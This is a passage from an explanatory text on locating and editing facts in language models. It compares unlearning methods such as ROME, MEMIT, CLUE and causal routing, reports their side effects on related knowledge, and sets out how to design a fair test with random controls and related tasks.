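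Qian and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowing where a fact was stored helped little in removing it. They injected 36 made-up facts into a model through known sets of weights, and a localisation score identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale). They then compared removing each fact through the model's own weights and through LoRA, a small set of added weights. Removing the fact where it was stored was the better option in only 17 cases. LoRA was better in 35, so always choosing LoRA would have been a far better rule than following the fact's location.

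The results are compatible because LACUNA makes editing easier than it is in ordinary models. Boglioni and colleagues put the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights, so changing only the weights that held the details to forget was almost certain to spare the rest. Ordinary training does nothing to separate details this way, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised.

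### Edits that spill over

An edit can leave neighbouring facts intact in a standard test and still cause errors elsewhere. CounterFact, the test released with ROME, checks facts about similar subjects. If an edit makes the model say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, the test might check that the model still gives French as Montesquieu's native language.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) changed this test by putting the edited statement in front of each question, so the prompt mentioned Darrieux before asking about Montesquieu. The table shows how often GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer inserted by the edit. MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

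| Model | Original test | With the edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on the change | 79% | 54% |

The unedited model's score also fell by 20 points on the new test, perhaps because models tend to repeat what they have just read, so the edited models should be compared with that fall. ROME's score fell by 26 points more than the unedited model's, MEMIT's by 22 more and fine-tuning's by 5 more. MEMIT looked best on the original test and fine-tuning on the new one, although fine-tuning works less well on rewordings of the edited fact.

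A score that compares only two answers can also miss changes in the probabilities of other words. After Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a smaller model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the museum also made "Vatican" more likely. They therefore measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' predictions over the whole vocabulary, which showed the same hidden damage from ROME and MEMIT.

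### Sorting shared parts from the rest

More recent methods are designed to handle shared parts directly. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts one circuit for what the model should forget and another for what it should keep. It then treats the connections as logic gates and uses a solver to choose which neurons to change.

Suppose a harmful answer needs neurons A and B together, and a harmless task needs only A. Changing B removes the harmful answer without affecting the harmless task, so B is a "forget" neuron. If either neuron alone could produce the harmful answer, both would have to change, and A would be a "conflict" neuron because the harmless task needs it. CLUE first trains the forget neurons only to forget, then trains the conflict neurons to forget the harmful answer while retaining the harmless task.

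Chen and colleagues report better forgetting and retention than with earlier localisation methods. Their targets for forgetting included hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They defined what to keep with four sets of prompts, which covered sentiment, logic, pronouns and whether one sentence follows from another. A forget neuron is therefore one that is unnecessary to the chosen retain circuit, but it may still matter for ordinary biology, which none of the four sets covers. Circuit searches also often miss backup components and return different circuits for the same task, so the sorting of neurons may be unreliable even for those four sets.

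The sorting can also go out of date as training changes the weights. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares several localisation strategies, including CLUE, and finds that gradient-based ones are better at identifying the parts that will matter after the update. Qian and colleagues reconsidered their choice of weights late in training. This improved the average result in all six of their evaluations, but most of the gains were tiny.

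In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) leave the weights unchanged and decide at each token whether to suppress the selected units. Small added networks read the model's activations and multiply each unit by a number between 0 and 1. In one test, these multipliers averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on text about the things to forget and 0.79 to 0.85 on text to retain. A unit shared by two tasks can therefore stay mostly on for one and off for the other.

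This works only if the added networks can distinguish the two kinds of text, which should be hardest for closely related topics. A multiplier of 0.8 also reduces the selected units' activation by about a fifth on text that the edit should not affect. The original weights are intact, so anyone with the model's files can restore the forgotten knowledge by removing the added networks.

### Designing a fair test

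These experiments suggest that a side-effect test for an edit should above all include related tasks, because they are the most likely to share parts with the target. Such tasks are easy to leave out. LACUNA always uses different types of details to forget and to keep, such as email addresses and phone numbers, because some methods did poorly when the types were the same. One method, AlphaEdit, could not separate similar data at all, and stronger settings reduced the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept almost equally.

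Testing an edited model on unrelated tasks and measuring its loss on general text can reveal damage that nobody predicted. But the loss is an average, so it can hide severe damage to the model's predictions of a few rare tokens, just as average faithfulness can hide failures on a few prompts.

The test also needs a matched random control. Until a localisation method beats a random choice of the same size, we can't conclude that its location helps. Random choices can be hard to beat. On a benchmark derived from TOFU, a standard set of unlearning questions, Qian and colleagues compared their method with ten ways of choosing which weights to update, one of them random. Under both training objectives they reported, the random choice scored higher than seven of the other nine.

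Finally, the editor should try several strengths of removal, since a weak edit may look safe only because it does little. Each task also needs enough questions to detect a drop in accuracy larger than the chosen tolerance. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 90%, the sampling error is about 2 points, so if the tolerance is 2 points, a drop that size could be due to chance.

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop revealing private phone numbers, and finds a circuit for recalling them. Editing the circuit should lower the model's score by at least 80 points on recalling private numbers and by at most 2 points on any other task.

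| Test | Intact model | Circuit weakened by half | Circuit removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private phone numbers (target) | 90% | 40% | 4% | 88% |
| Public helpline numbers (related) | 85% | 71% | 38% | 84% |
| Verb agreement | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Addition | 92% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Loss on general text | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.81 | 2.82 |

Removing the circuit cuts accuracy by 86 points on private numbers and by only 1 point each on verb agreement and addition. But it also cuts accuracy on helpline numbers by 47 points, which could matter a great deal to someone looking for help. The edit would pass if only the first three tasks were tested. Averaging would also hide the helpline loss. If 20 unrelated tasks each lost 1 point, the average loss including helplines would be only about 3 points.

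Weakening the circuit by half doesn't solve the problem, since the model still reveals 40% of the private numbers and has already lost 14 points on helplines. The random set barely affects either kind of number, so the damage comes from what these particular parts do, which is probably to recall phone numbers in general. The circuit may be a correct account of how the model recalls a private number, but to block only the private numbers, the developer would need to find what distinguishes them from public ones or use another method.
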